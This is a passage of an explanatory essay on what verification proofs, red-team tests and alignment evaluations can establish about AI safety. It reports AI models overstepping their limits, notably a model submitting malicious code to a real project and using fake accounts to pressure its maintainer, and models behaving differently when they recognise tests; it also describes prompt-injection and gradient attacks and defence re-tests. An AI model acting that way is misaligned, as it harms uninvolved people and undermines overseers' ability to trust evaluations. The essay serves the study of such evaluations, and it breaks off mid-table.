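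Mathiesen and colleagues obtained what they call "a certificate of safety of 87%" for a model of a vehicle, using a network with three hidden layers of 128 neurons. This was a large improvement on the older method in their comparison, which gave 0% or ran out of computing resources. But a certificate of 87% still allows a 13% chance of leaving the safe set within the time limit. It also depends on engineers knowing the probability distribution of the disturbances, which for a car would include gusts of wind and bumps in the road.

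Yang and colleagues verified learned functions for all nine control tasks they tested, which had two to six state dimensions. Each function marks out a safe region. The solver has to prove that no state in the region breaks the safety constraint, and that a system in the region will still be there one step later. The networks had two hidden layers of 32 neurons each.

In seven of the nine tasks, however, the proof is about an approximation of the task. Their solver handles only functions made of straight-line pieces, so they trained neural networks to imitate any curved equations. They had no equations for the robot dog, so they fitted a network to recorded movements. The table shows five of the tasks, and its last column gives the share of truly safe states that the verified region includes, estimated from simulated runs of 100 steps.

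| Task | State dimensions | What the proof uses | Safe states included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving an object along a line | 2 | The task's own equations | 94% |
| Keeping a car in its lane | 4 | The task's own equations | 75% |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 4 | A network fitted to the motion | 40% |
| Moving a robot arm near a wall | 6 | The task's own equations of motion, with a network fitted to the constraint | 40% |
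| Steering a robot dog round an obstacle | 5 | A network fitted to the motion | 87% |

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the fitted networks do not match real robots exactly, but say this does not affect the tasks' value as a benchmark, because one can treat the networks as the systems under study. That is a good answer for people who compare verifiers, but the owner of a robot dog still needs to know how far the real dog can depart from the network's prediction. If engineers could prove a maximum prediction error, which they cannot do through experiments alone, the solver could check every state within that distance of the predicted one, much as Murray's method adds an allowance for rounding.

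The last column of the table matters because a function that rates every state as unsafe passes both checks. Its safe region is empty, so no state in it can break the constraint or lead outside. When Yang and colleagues left out a step that enlarges the region, the robot arm's region shrank to nothing. If a paper reports "formally verified" without the size of the region, the proof could cover no states.

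Two 2025 papers offer very different guarantees for "certified" learned functions. In *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)*, a network only approximately solves the equations that define the safe region. A solver proves a limit on the error over the whole domain, and the paper uses that limit to compute regions that are certain to contain the safe region or to lie inside it. *Data-Driven Certificate Synthesis* learns its function from samples and gives a probabilistic guarantee. The guarantee relies on a compression set, which is a subset of the samples that is enough to determine the result. If a few samples determine a function that fits all the rest, it will probably also fit new samples from the same source. This method can do without a solver, but like conformal prediction, it guarantees nothing about any particular new case.

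### The scale of verification in 2026

The yearly verification contest now includes a benchmark drawn from the nine tasks. Ladner and colleagues report that three tools solved all 12 of its problems in 2026, proving six and finding counterexamples for the other six. Three other tools found all six counterexamples but proved nothing. The even split is unsurprising because the benchmark supplies two functions per task, one straight from initial training and one that Yang and colleagues had corrected.

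A second benchmark concerns the stability of a drone that moves in a vertical plane. It also replaces the drone's real motion with a small network. Two tools solved all 80 problems, and the other tools proved none.

These systems are tiny compared with the largest image classifier in the contest, which has 138 million parameters. The winning tool proved all 18 properties for that classifier, but each property concerns small changes to one picture, whereas a barrier function has to work across the entire state space. Yang and colleagues note that the computation needed for verification typically grows exponentially with the number of state dimensions. Without their methods for simplifying the networks, several tasks with four or five dimensions exceeded a two-hour limit. A headline about a verified network with millions of parameters is therefore little evidence that anyone could verify a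 six-jointed robot, whose state has at least 12 dimensions (an angle and a speed for each joint).

### The same structure for advanced AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, the 2024 proposal by David Dalrymple and others, applies this structure to AI in general. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. For the braking car, the world model is the assumption about deceleration, the specification is that the car never hits the wall, and the proof is the short calculation about B.

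The proposal grades world models, specifications and methods of support on separate scales. A flawless proof about a crude learned simulator therefore deserves a high grade for the proof and a low one for the simulator. Averaging the grades would be a mistake, because a failure in any one component is enough to cause harm.

A simple inequality shows how the uncertainties combine:

> chance of harm ≤ chance of harm if the model is adequate + chance that the model is inadequate.

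Suppose a verifier proves that the chance of harm inside the model is at most one in a million, and experts are 99% confident that the model is adequate. The overall bound on the chance of harm is then about 1%, almost all of it from the chance that the model is inadequate. Tightening the proven bound to one in a billion would make no practical difference. A paper that advertises only the one-in-a-million figure leaves out most of the overall bound.

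Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro make a stronger claim in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), whose subtitle is "the only path to controllable AGI". They propose building artificial general intelligence that provably satisfies requirements written by people. Advanced AI would help write the programs and proofs. People would not have to trust that AI, because a much simpler program can check a proof, and suitable hardware could block any code that lacks one.

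One argument for relying on proofs is that even a superintelligent system cannot do what is provably impossible, whereas tests leave gaps that a sufficiently clever system might find. This is correct for what a proof rules out, but a clever system can also look for gaps in the proof's model of the world. In 2014, researchers showed that repeatedly reading one row of some memory chips can change data in neighbouring rows, an effect now known as Rowhammer. A proof that memory changes only when a program writes to it would still be mathematically valid, but an attacker could use Rowhammer to change the memory anyway.

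### Whether the difficulty only moves

Andrew Dickson's 2024 essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* and the software-testing specialist Zac Hatfield-Dodds both object that such proposals move the hard part of the problem into the world model and the specification. Dickson adds that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of rules from which to write a model, and that even with such rules, nobody could measure the starting conditions precisely enough.

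Engineers might prove that the software in a DNA synthesis machine produces only sequences with a valid digital signature from a licensing authority. This proof needs a model of the computer and some cryptographic assumptions, and it resembles verification that people have already done. Proving that the machine never produces a sequence that could start a pandemic would need a model of how any sequence would behave in living cells and how the resulting organism would spread between people. The signature requirement is worth having, but it prevents a pandemic only if the authority never signs a dangerous sequence.

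Supporters can fairly reply that their definition states the dependence on a world model, so it is not a hidden flaw. They can also point out that testing has the same dependence in a less visible form, because a tester who declares a system ready assumes that real use will resemble the tests. When the model is written down, other people can at least look for what it omits, such as wet roads.

They can also point out that a model only has to include everything that could happen, not match the world exactly. An engineer who assumes that a car brakes at "more than 5 m/s²" doesn't need to know the real figure, and the proof then covers every road from damp to dry. But the less the engineer knows, the more cautious the system has to be. A car has to leave a longer gap to the vehicle ahead. For an AI system that talks to millions of people, a model that included every possible reaction might rule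 out every useful answer.

Another reply is to monitor the world model during use and switch to a safer backup system when the model's predictions fail. This works for slow processes with a harmless resting state, such as a chemical plant that operators can shut down gradually. It works less well when the first sign of error comes too late, as with the car, or when the harmful act cannot be undone.

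The objection is therefore strongest against open-ended systems and weak against narrow ones. Progress in automated proof makes it more important. An AI coding assistant wrote most of the verifier that came second in the 2026 contest, so the hope that AI would reduce the work of verification looks reasonable. But automating proofs does not make it easier to find out how a pathogen spreads or to agree on which effects of an AI system count as harm.

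The word "guaranteed" can cover claims that depend on very different things:

| Claim | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| Inside a model that meets the barrier conditions, the system never leaves the safe set | Nothing further; this is a theorem |
| The car stops before the wall | The road allows more than 7 m/s² and the sensors are accurate |
| A verified AI system meets its specification in use | The world model is adequate, and the running program matches the verified one |
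| A verified AI system causes no serious harm | All of that, and the specification excludes every serious harm |
| Proof is the only path to controllable AGI | An argument that every alternative fails, which no theorem supplies |

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* defines its guarantees as relative to a world model, so they belong in the third row. Readers who shorten "guaranteed safe relative to a world model" to "guaranteed safe" turn this into a fourth-row claim, and the approach's name encourages them to do so. Tegmark and Omohundro's subtitle, "the only path to controllable AGI", belongs in the last row. Proving that one design is safe would not show that every other approach fails, though the subtitle could still be true.

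### A test on narrower problems

The British research agency ARIA is funding this approach through a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI. The programme aims to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that uses world models and proofs to reduce the risks of other AI systems. In effect this is a very ambitious shield, so it depends on its model just as the braking controller does. The intended applications include energy networks, telecommunications and clinical trials. Energy networks seem the most promising, because engineers have good equations for the flow of electricity, while nobody has comparable equations for how a patient will respond to a new drug.

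A benchmark in the 2026 verification contest, separate from that programme, indicates what verifiers can already do for power grids. Its networks predict how to run a grid when demand changes. The properties limit how far a prediction may break the rules for power balance, transmission lines, generators and voltages. The winning tool settled 68 of the 69 problems, proving 62 and finding counterexamples for 6. Each problem covers a range of demand around one case for which engineers know a workable solution. The benchmark's designers say the changes in demand do not exactly match physical laws.

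## What it shows when attacks and tests find no failure

Nobody can write equations for a public chatbot's language model like those for a power grid, so its developers rely mostly on tests. They collect difficult cases or ask people to attack the system, and report how often it fails. If they find no failures, calling the system robust still claims more than the tests have shown.

### Zero failures in n tests

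A run of clean tests puts a limit on a system's failure rate p, as in the earlier example of 10,000 runs without a failure, provided the tests are independent and p is the same each time. At 95% confidence, the limit after n tests is the p for which (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. For n above about 30, this is very close to

> p = 3/n.

A thousand clean tests are therefore consistent with a failure rate as high as 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million uses. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but a thousand tests can't show that. To lower that limit to one in a million, the tester needs three million clean tests.

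*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons, some of whom were claiming zero deaths or even zero complications from endoscopic operations. A surgeon who has done 60 such operations without complications can rule out only complication rates above 5%.

The same arithmetic applies to AI agents. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as a web page. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that such attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 succeeded in none of 129 browser scenarios. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of those the agent will meet, attacks could still succeed in up to 2.3% of them (3/129). The article also reports a more general test in which the success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, so the headline's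 "may have" is justified.

The rule also assumes that the tester notices every failure. If the tester catches only half of them, the limit doubles to 6/n. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises asking how thoroughly a trial's investigators looked for harm, how many patients they followed, and for how long, before drawing conclusions from a count of zero.

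Because a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, testers can easily mistake repeated samples for independent tests. A tester who sends 100 prompts ten times each gets 1,000 answers, but if 1% of all prompts fail every time, there is a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) that none of those prompts is among the 100. For failures of this kind, n is 100 and the limit is 3%, not 0.3%. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found that a small number of combinations of prompt and model accounted for most of the failures. Several of these failed in all three samples, while 81.7% of all combinations produced no failure in three samples.

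When a test finds no failures, testers can learn more by measuring how close each prompt came to causing one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability that a given prompt produces a harmful answer, even if that probability is tiny. They then extrapolate from the ten riskiest prompts in a small test to the riskiest prompt in a much larger set. With tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts and forecasts for 10,000 to 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. This improves on counting failures, but it assumes that the prompts in use come from the same source as those in the test and that attackers do not adapt to the model.

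### When an attacker chooses the inputs

The 3/n rule no longer applies when somebody is looking for failures. It limits how often the system fails on inputs like those in the test, whereas an attacker needs only one input that works. (A model that behaves differently when tested also breaks the link between test and use.)

Suppose one in a billion of the possible small changes to a photograph makes a classifier mislabel it. A tester who tries 100,000 random changes will almost certainly find no failure. An attacker with a copy of the classifier can calculate its gradient, which shows how its label scores respond to a slight change in each colour value. The attacker moves every value in the direction that makes a wrong label more likely, recalculates and repeats, and may reach one of the rare failures within a few dozen steps.

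Tests of a defence therefore need to search at least as well as a real attacker. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is fully specified, using knowledge of how it works, and limited only by the threat model. The paper also points out that an attacker has to find only one way past a defence, while the defender has to show that none exists.

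### Re-tests of published defences

Athalye and colleagues re-tested the defences in nine papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine papers argued, without a proof, that their defences were robust against attackers with full knowledge of the network. Seven of the defences relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning they made the gradient useless for finding adversarial examples without removing those examples. They defeated six of the seven completely and one partially.

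Thermometer encoding is a clear example. It replaces each colour value with a row of zeros and ones, like the rising column in a thermometer. A slight change of colour usually leaves the row unchanged, so an attacker can't use the gradient to find a damaging change. The inventors knew this and designed a special search to attack their own defence. Against this search, the encoding combined with adversarial training (training on attacked images) kept 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of about 8/255. Athalye and colleagues used a smooth approximation of the encoding to recover a usable gradient, and accuracy fell to 30%. Adversarial training alone scored 47% in their tests, so adding the encoding had made the network less robust.

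The original paper's results already showed that its attack with full knowledge of the defence was not working properly. That attack reduced accuracy only to 80%, while attack images made on a different network reduced it to 67%. Extra knowledge cannot hurt an attacker, so the attack with full knowledge should have reduced accuracy at least as far.

Athalye and colleagues list this and four similar signs, and warn that the signs may miss some cases. Other researchers then began to treat the absence of all five as proof that a defence was sound. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) argues that the list is not a conclusive test.

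By 2020 almost every new defence paper included an adaptive attack, up from about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) re-tested 13 defences from leading conferences and substantially reduced the accuracy of all 13, most of them to the level of an undefended network. The re-tests needed no new techniques. Many of the original papers had reused an attack designed for an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one.

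Tramèr and colleagues chose the 13 defences to illustrate different ideas, so the sample is not random. But they chose before knowing the results and reported on every defence. They also contacted the defences' inventors. One group did not reply, and the rest acknowledged that the attacks worked. Tramèr and colleagues add that some of the techniques might still improve robustness in another form, though a strong adaptive test would have to support that claim.

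*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) counts over thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective. Breaking a single defence is no longer enough for a research paper, so researchers may never have properly re-tested many others. These failures are one reason for the interest in certificates.

Critics can overstate their results too. In their abstract, Athalye and colleagues separate the six defenses they defeated completely from the one they defeated partially, but in their conclusion they say they circumvented seven of nine. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) also says that all seven were defeated. The partially defeated defense, which cleans up images of handwritten digits before classifying them, still had 55% accuracy under attack.

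Researchers still test some defences with unsuitable attacks. Some recent defences add "dummy" classes to a classifier to absorb attacked images. According to *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026), standard attacks succeed if any class outscores the correct one, so they push the image into a dummy class, which does the defended system no harm. The tests therefore overestimate its robustness. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) finds the same mistake in work on privacy, where defences are meant to stop people from reconstructing a model's training data. Researchers kept using attacks with fixed methods and settings, and simple adaptive changes recovered substantially more of the data.

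The record for language models is similar. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) re-tested 12 recent defences and got past most of them more than 90% of the time, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

### What an attack success rate counts

Papers on language models usually summarise such tests as an attack success rate, with a chosen judge deciding what counts as a success. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that many comparisons between these rates are meaningless. They note that, despite the name, the denominator is usually the number of goals, such as harmful requests, not the number of attacks. A goal may count as achieved if any one of many attempts succeeds.

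If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. For p = 1% and K = 100, this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Two papers can therefore correctly report 1% and 63% for the same system if one gives the success rate per attempt and the other gives the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts.

Attempts on real systems are not independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates for an older Anthropic model after 1, 10 and 100 attempts:

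| Attempts | Independent, 1% each | Independent, 4.7% each | Measured, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 10% | 38% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% | 63.0% |

The two 63% figures match by coincidence. The measured rate rises from 4.7% more slowly than it would if attempts were independent, probably because some targets resist nearly every attack while others fail quickly. The formula is therefore a poor way to convert a published one-attempt rate into a rate for 100 attempts, which has to be measured.

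Chouldechova and colleagues found a well-known paper that reported success rates of 89% and 31% for two attack methods on the same model. The 89% came from choosing among 392 answers per request, and the 31% came from a single answer. The researchers also sent a set of plain requests, with no attack method, 50 times each to a model that had seemed among the safest in an earlier study. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. The best of the 17 attack methods in that study had scored 88%, under a slightly different judge, so most of its apparent effectiveness may have come from the number of tries.

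Developers' own figures also differ in what they count. For one browser test, Anthropic gives an adaptive attacker 100 attempts per environment and calculates the percentage of attempts that succeed. If the attacker succeeds exactly once in each of ten environments, the rate is 1%, even though every environment was breached.

The requests used in a test can be a poor match for the claim. The earlier study used 160 "harmful" requests, one of which asks for tips on using adult dating apps. It reported that attacks succeeded over 80% of the time in the category of political activities that OpenAI prohibits. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests in that category and judged that answering one would clearly break the policy, answering seven might, and answering two would not.

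The judge is usually another language model, and it makes mistakes. Suppose two systems each give 50 harmful and 50 harmless answers, and the judge is right about 80 of the 100 answers from each. Its errors can still fall differently:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers that the judge flags | 38 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| Harmless answers that the judge flags | 8 of 50 | 15 of 50 |
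| Reported success rate | 46% | 60% |

System A looks safer, although both systems are equally harmful. The two reported rates come from Chouldechova and colleagues, and the counts follow from them. Such a misleading comparison can happen in practice, since another team noticed that its judges often misread one Claude model's safe answers as harmful but rarely did so with other models.

Even if the judge makes no mistakes, the measured failure rate depends on how failure is defined. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) reports results under three definitions: harmful answers only, harmful answers plus any failure to refuse, and both of those plus gibberish. A developer who chooses a definition after seeing the results can pick the one that gives the success rate they want.

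The setting matters at least as much. VentureBeat reports that 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment all failed. When the model operated a graphical interface, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Anthropic published all of these figures, and "0% attack success" would be an accurate quotation from them, but it would describe only the coding environment.

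### What adaptive tests can establish

A successful attack disproves the guarantee for the version and threat model tested. Failed attacks are weaker evidence that the guarantee holds, and how strongly they support it depends on how good the attackers were.

Readers can look for signs that the attack was competent. It should succeed easily against an undefended version of the system. It should also succeed every time against an image classifier if there is no limit on the size of the change, because the attacker can swap in another picture. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating the Evaluators* that many robustness tests use unverified attack code and unequal computing budgets. They built a benchmark that ranks the attack programs.

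Some recent papers acknowledge that their attacks were weak. *AgentDyn* (2026) tested three language models with manually adapted attacks. The attack success rate rose from 0.9% to 3.0% on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 5.0% to 5.6% on GPT-5.1. The paper concludes that attacks are developing more slowly than defences, so the low rates may partly reflect weak attacks. *APEX* (2026) reports that adaptive attacks had a 0% success rate against its defence on two benchmarks. On a third, an automated attack did little better than the original ones, and the paper leaves that result out of its adaptive tests because the attack put so little extra pressure on the defence.

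A defence can also score well by making the system useless. *AutoDojo* (2026) re-tested defences for AI agents with attacks that adapt automatically. With one filter in place, two models completed only 1.7% of their ordinary tasks, compared with 46.7% and 36.7% without it. Even so, attacks on that filter succeeded more often once they adapted. Adaptation made little difference against two other defences, Progent and ROPE, and ROPE also let the agents do most of their work. This is some evidence that ROPE works, though it has been tested against only this one kind of adaptive attack.

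A claim should get more credit each time capable people try to disprove it and fail. Adversarial training is the best example among image defences. Athalye and colleagues could not reduce its claimed accuracy in 2018, and *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* still lists it as holding up in 2026. However, it scales poorly to large models and does not protect against kinds of image changes that the training left out.

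Good tests are also getting easier to run. In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues wrote that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". The early 2025 version of *AutoAdvExBench* reported that an AI agent had broken 21% of a set of real defences from research papers, and the later conference version reported 37% for a group of agents. Models have improved greatly since then, so researchers now have less excuse for publishing a defence they have tested only against old attacks.

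### Raising the attacker's costs

Developers can reply that a defence doesn't have to stop every attack to be worth having. In the Opus 4.6 figures, safeguards lowered the attack success rate at the 200th attempt from 78.6% to 57.1%. The defence is still far from robust, but some attackers will give up.

Athalye and colleagues reject this reasoning for image classifiers. They write that robustness has not increased if finding an adversarial example takes ten seconds instead of one. Nasr and colleagues accept that security can depend on how much computing an attack needs, as in cryptography, where breaking a code would take more computing than anyone has, but not when a defence can be broken in a day on ordinary hardware.

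Both sides have a point, because the value of making attacks harder depends on who has to do the extra work and how often. Suppose each attempt succeeds 1% of the time, and the operator detects a fifth of the failed attempts and closes the attacker's account. The attacker then has about a 5% chance of succeeding before the account is closed, compared with 63% for someone who can make 100 attempts without interruption. The benefit shrinks if new accounts are free. It nearly disappears if one person can find a working attack and publish it, since everyone else then succeeds on the first attempt.

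*Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) warns that it is hard to tell whether a defence has removed adversarial examples or only made them harder to find. Reporting the attacker's effort can be useful in either case, but "robust" is justified only if the failures are gone. If a defence makes attacks harder, the paper should therefore say how much harder, for example "the median attacker in our test needed 40 attempts instead of 5".

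## What alignment evaluations establish

A chatbot can withstand every attack that testers try and still do harm when nobody is attacking it. Researchers therefore also test alignment, which the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) describes as whether a model reliably acts as intended, including keeping to the limits it has been given. Testers create a situation where the model could misbehave, run it many times and count how often the model misbehaves.

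The test produces a score, such as "took the forbidden action in 1% of runs". Developers and regulators want to know something else: whether the model is aligned, or whether the risk of releasing it is low. Engineers in other fields deal with such gaps by writing a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, divide a safety case into a claim, the evidence, and the argument that connects them. For an alignment score, the argument needs at least four assumptions:

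| From | To | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The model scored well | The model has the trait | The test measures the trait it is named after |
| The model did no harm | The model would not choose to do harm | It was able to, and the testers drew out its full ability |
| The model behaves well in tests | The model behaves well | It acts the same way when it does not suspect a test |
| This version behaves well here | The product behaves well in use | The version, safeguards and setting match |

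### A test that reached real people

In July 2026, AISI tested how well AI models could break into a simulated computer network. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the tests deliberately gave the models access to the open internet and switched off some safety filters. In 10 of 122 runs, a model took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports nine such runs out of 43 for its own model, Claude Mythos 5. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused.

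AISI staff then studied this behaviour in simulations (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). They first recreated the moment before the attack. On long tasks, a program regularly replaces the record of a model's earlier work with a summary. The researchers edited that summary to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, then either let the model carry on or asked it about the situation.

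After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the rules. But when it carried on with the task, it attacked in every run, even with 16 edits. The researchers then added a section to the summary telling it not to attack, and it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

In a broader test, the researchers gave eight models 100 simulated hacking challenges, each with a permitted target. They counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to anyone else, and read the models' written reasoning to find out why this didn't happen in the other runs. The GPT models are OpenAI's and the rest are Anthropic's.

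| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
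| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

### What the score measures

An evaluator who only asked Mythos 5 about the attack would have rated it well. Such a question tests whether a model can recognise harm, which doesn't establish that it will refrain from causing it. In the recreated incident, six of the seven models tested often attacked in situations where, if asked, they said an attack would harm real people. The size of this gap between answers and actions depends on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models.

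Another weakness of question-and-answer tests is that a more capable model tends to get more answers right on any subject, including ethics. In 2024, Richard Ren and others at the Center for AI Safety compared safety benchmarks with measures of general capability and found that scores on many of the safety benchmarks closely track capability. They called it "safetywashing" when a developer makes a model more capable, its safety scores rise, and the developer announces progress on safety.

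Suppose a safety score and a capability score have a correlation of 0.9 across 30 models. Capability then accounts for 81% (0.9²) of the variation in the safety score. The remaining 19% has to contain both the safety trait and all the measurement error.

A safety benchmark can be useful even when its scores correlate strongly with capability. A more capable medical chatbot, for example, gives safer advice because it knows which drugs interact. Nor does a low correlation show that a benchmark is good, since random scores would also have one. The correlation matters when someone credits a particular training method with an improvement in safety. They should compare models of similar capability, or show that the score rose by more than the gain in capability predicts.

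In the hacking challenges, greater capability seems to have had the opposite effect on the scores. The attack rate rose from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra, and from 8% for Opus 4.8 to 60% for Mythos 5. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that more capable models may get past more of the obstacles. If so, the attack rate measures a mixture of willingness and skill.

These problems of construct validity (how far a test measures the quality it is named after) also occur outside safety. According to Gringras and Salahshoor, a 2025 review by Bean and others examined 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and made eight recommendations for improving their validity. The reviewers asked, for example, whether a popular set of programming exercises validly measures coding ability. "Alignment" is much vaguer than coding ability, so tests of it need at least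 as much checking.

### Unable or unwilling

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored 0% in the hacking challenges, but they gave different reasons for not attacking. Opus 5.5 mainly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside its task, while GPT-5.5 mainly cited practical obstacles and might have attacked if it had been easier. By score alone, GPT-5.5 would rank among the best-behaved models. These reasons are only indicative, because transcripts often contained a mixture of reasons and the researchers relied on what the models wrote. Opus 4.8's score of 8% may also be too low, because the model often ran out of room for its working record before the challenge ended.

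Tests of dangerous abilities depend even more on drawing out everything the model can do. Gringras and Salahshoor show how small shortfalls compound. If a test falls short in nine ways (an older model, no tools, no extended reasoning and so on) and each leaves 95% of the model's performance, the test shows only 63% of it (0.95⁹). At 90% each, it shows 39%. They point out that the factors are not independent, so this is only an illustration. Shortfalls that make AI look worse at clinical diagnosis would make a model look safer in a test of whether it can help make a weapon.

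An audit found that only 21.2% of full-text papers on reasoning models, and only 2.2% of the abstracts, state whether the tester had reasoning switched on. A safety claim needs to include the same information. A model might also deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging, and better tools and more attempts would not necessarily reveal it.

### Whether models can tell a test from real use

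A model that recognises a test could behave differently during it, so its results may be poor evidence of how it behaves in real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. They showed each model 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and asked up to five questions about each transcript, such as whether the exchange seemed to serve a practical purpose. A transcript's score is the share of answers that point to a test.

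Models also label many real conversations as tests, so correctly labeling test transcripts would be weak evidence that they can tell the two apart. Li and colleagues use AUROC, which is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen real one, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In each of the three companies' model families, the newest model scored highest, so future models will probably be better at recognizing tests.

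The exact figures depend on the method. A fixed set of questions can understate a model's ability by up to 0.08, which is more than the gap between Claude Opus 4.6 (0.89) and GPT-5.4 (0.83). On two benchmarks of practical work, GPT-5.4 identified tests about 90% of the time when asked about the exchange's origin, but almost never when asked about the motive behind it. The figures also depend on which model wrote the real conversations, because all the models tended to rate those written by Claude as more genuine.

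Li and colleagues measure whether a model can recognise a test when asked, and treat the result as an upper limit on what it notices unprompted. A model's written reasoning gives a lower limit, because a model can notice a test without mentioning it. The two limits can be far apart. In the hacking challenges, Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in 2% of runs, but named alignment testing 45% of the time when asked afterwards about the task's purpose.

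### Better conduct or better recognition

Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 attacked much less in the hacking challenges, but they also suspected an alignment test much more often. The drop in attacks may mean that the models behave better, or that they are better at recognizing tests.

A little algebra shows why the attack rate cannot settle this. Let w be the share of runs in which the model recognises the test, a its attack rate in those runs, and b its attack rate in the rest. The tester observes

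> attack rate = w·a + (1 − w)·b.

The figure that matters for real use is closer to b. Suppose a model attacks in 1% of runs and never attacks when it recognises a test, so that a is zero:

| Share of runs in which the model recognises the test | Attack rate when it does not |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1% |
| 50% | 2% |
| 90% | 10% |
| 98% | 50% |

The observed score is the same in all four rows. The model in the last row would be nearly as dangerous as Mythos 5 whenever it believed the situation was real.

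Looking only at runs in which the model wrote nothing about a test will still include some in which it recognized one. Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which models without extended reasoning mentioned tests less than 1% of the time but did not obviously behave as if they were unaware of them. The remaining runs may also differ from the excluded ones in other ways, such as having more realistic scenarios or fewer chances to attack.

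Good conduct could also cause the suspicion. A model that stops to consider whether an action would hurt somebody may then notice that the situation looks like an alignment test. The figures for Mythos 5 also show that recognition does not always prevent an attack. If 60% of runs included an attack and the model later identified 45% of the same runs as alignment tests, both must have happened in at least 5% of them.

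To separate the explanations, researchers have to change a model's recognition of tests while keeping everything else the same. Several studies cited by Li and colleagues come close to this. They alter the internal signals that carry this recognition, and the model's safety-related behaviour changes. This is the most promising approach, but it requires access to the model's internals, which outsiders do not have for the leading commercial models. The alteration might also affect more than recognition. More realistic tests would help too, and AISI is working on them.

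XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes AISI and Anthropic as disagreeing over whether the improvement comes from better training or from the model recognizing tests. AISI's published position is more cautious. Järviniemi and colleagues say only that they cannot confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment.

A different kind of recognition can make a model look worse. If it believes that its targets are simulated, it may attack them because it thinks nobody will get hurt. GPT-6 Astra correctly wrote in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% may overstate what it would do on the real internet. Such beliefs can also be wrong. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which testers told Claude models that they were in a simulation without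 internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet, and they broke into real systems. AISI therefore recommends treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model has said that it is in a simulation.

### From a scenario to a real-world rate

"Mythos 5 attacks innocent people 60% of the time" would also be an overclaim, but one that overstates the danger. The 60% comes from simulated hacking challenges that began with a summary of failed attempts and ran without the usual safeguards against hacking. Such tests are a sensible way to find out whether a model will ever attack innocent people and to compare it with other models, but they don't measure how often customers will see this behaviour.

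The choice of runs to count makes an enormous difference:

| What happened | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|
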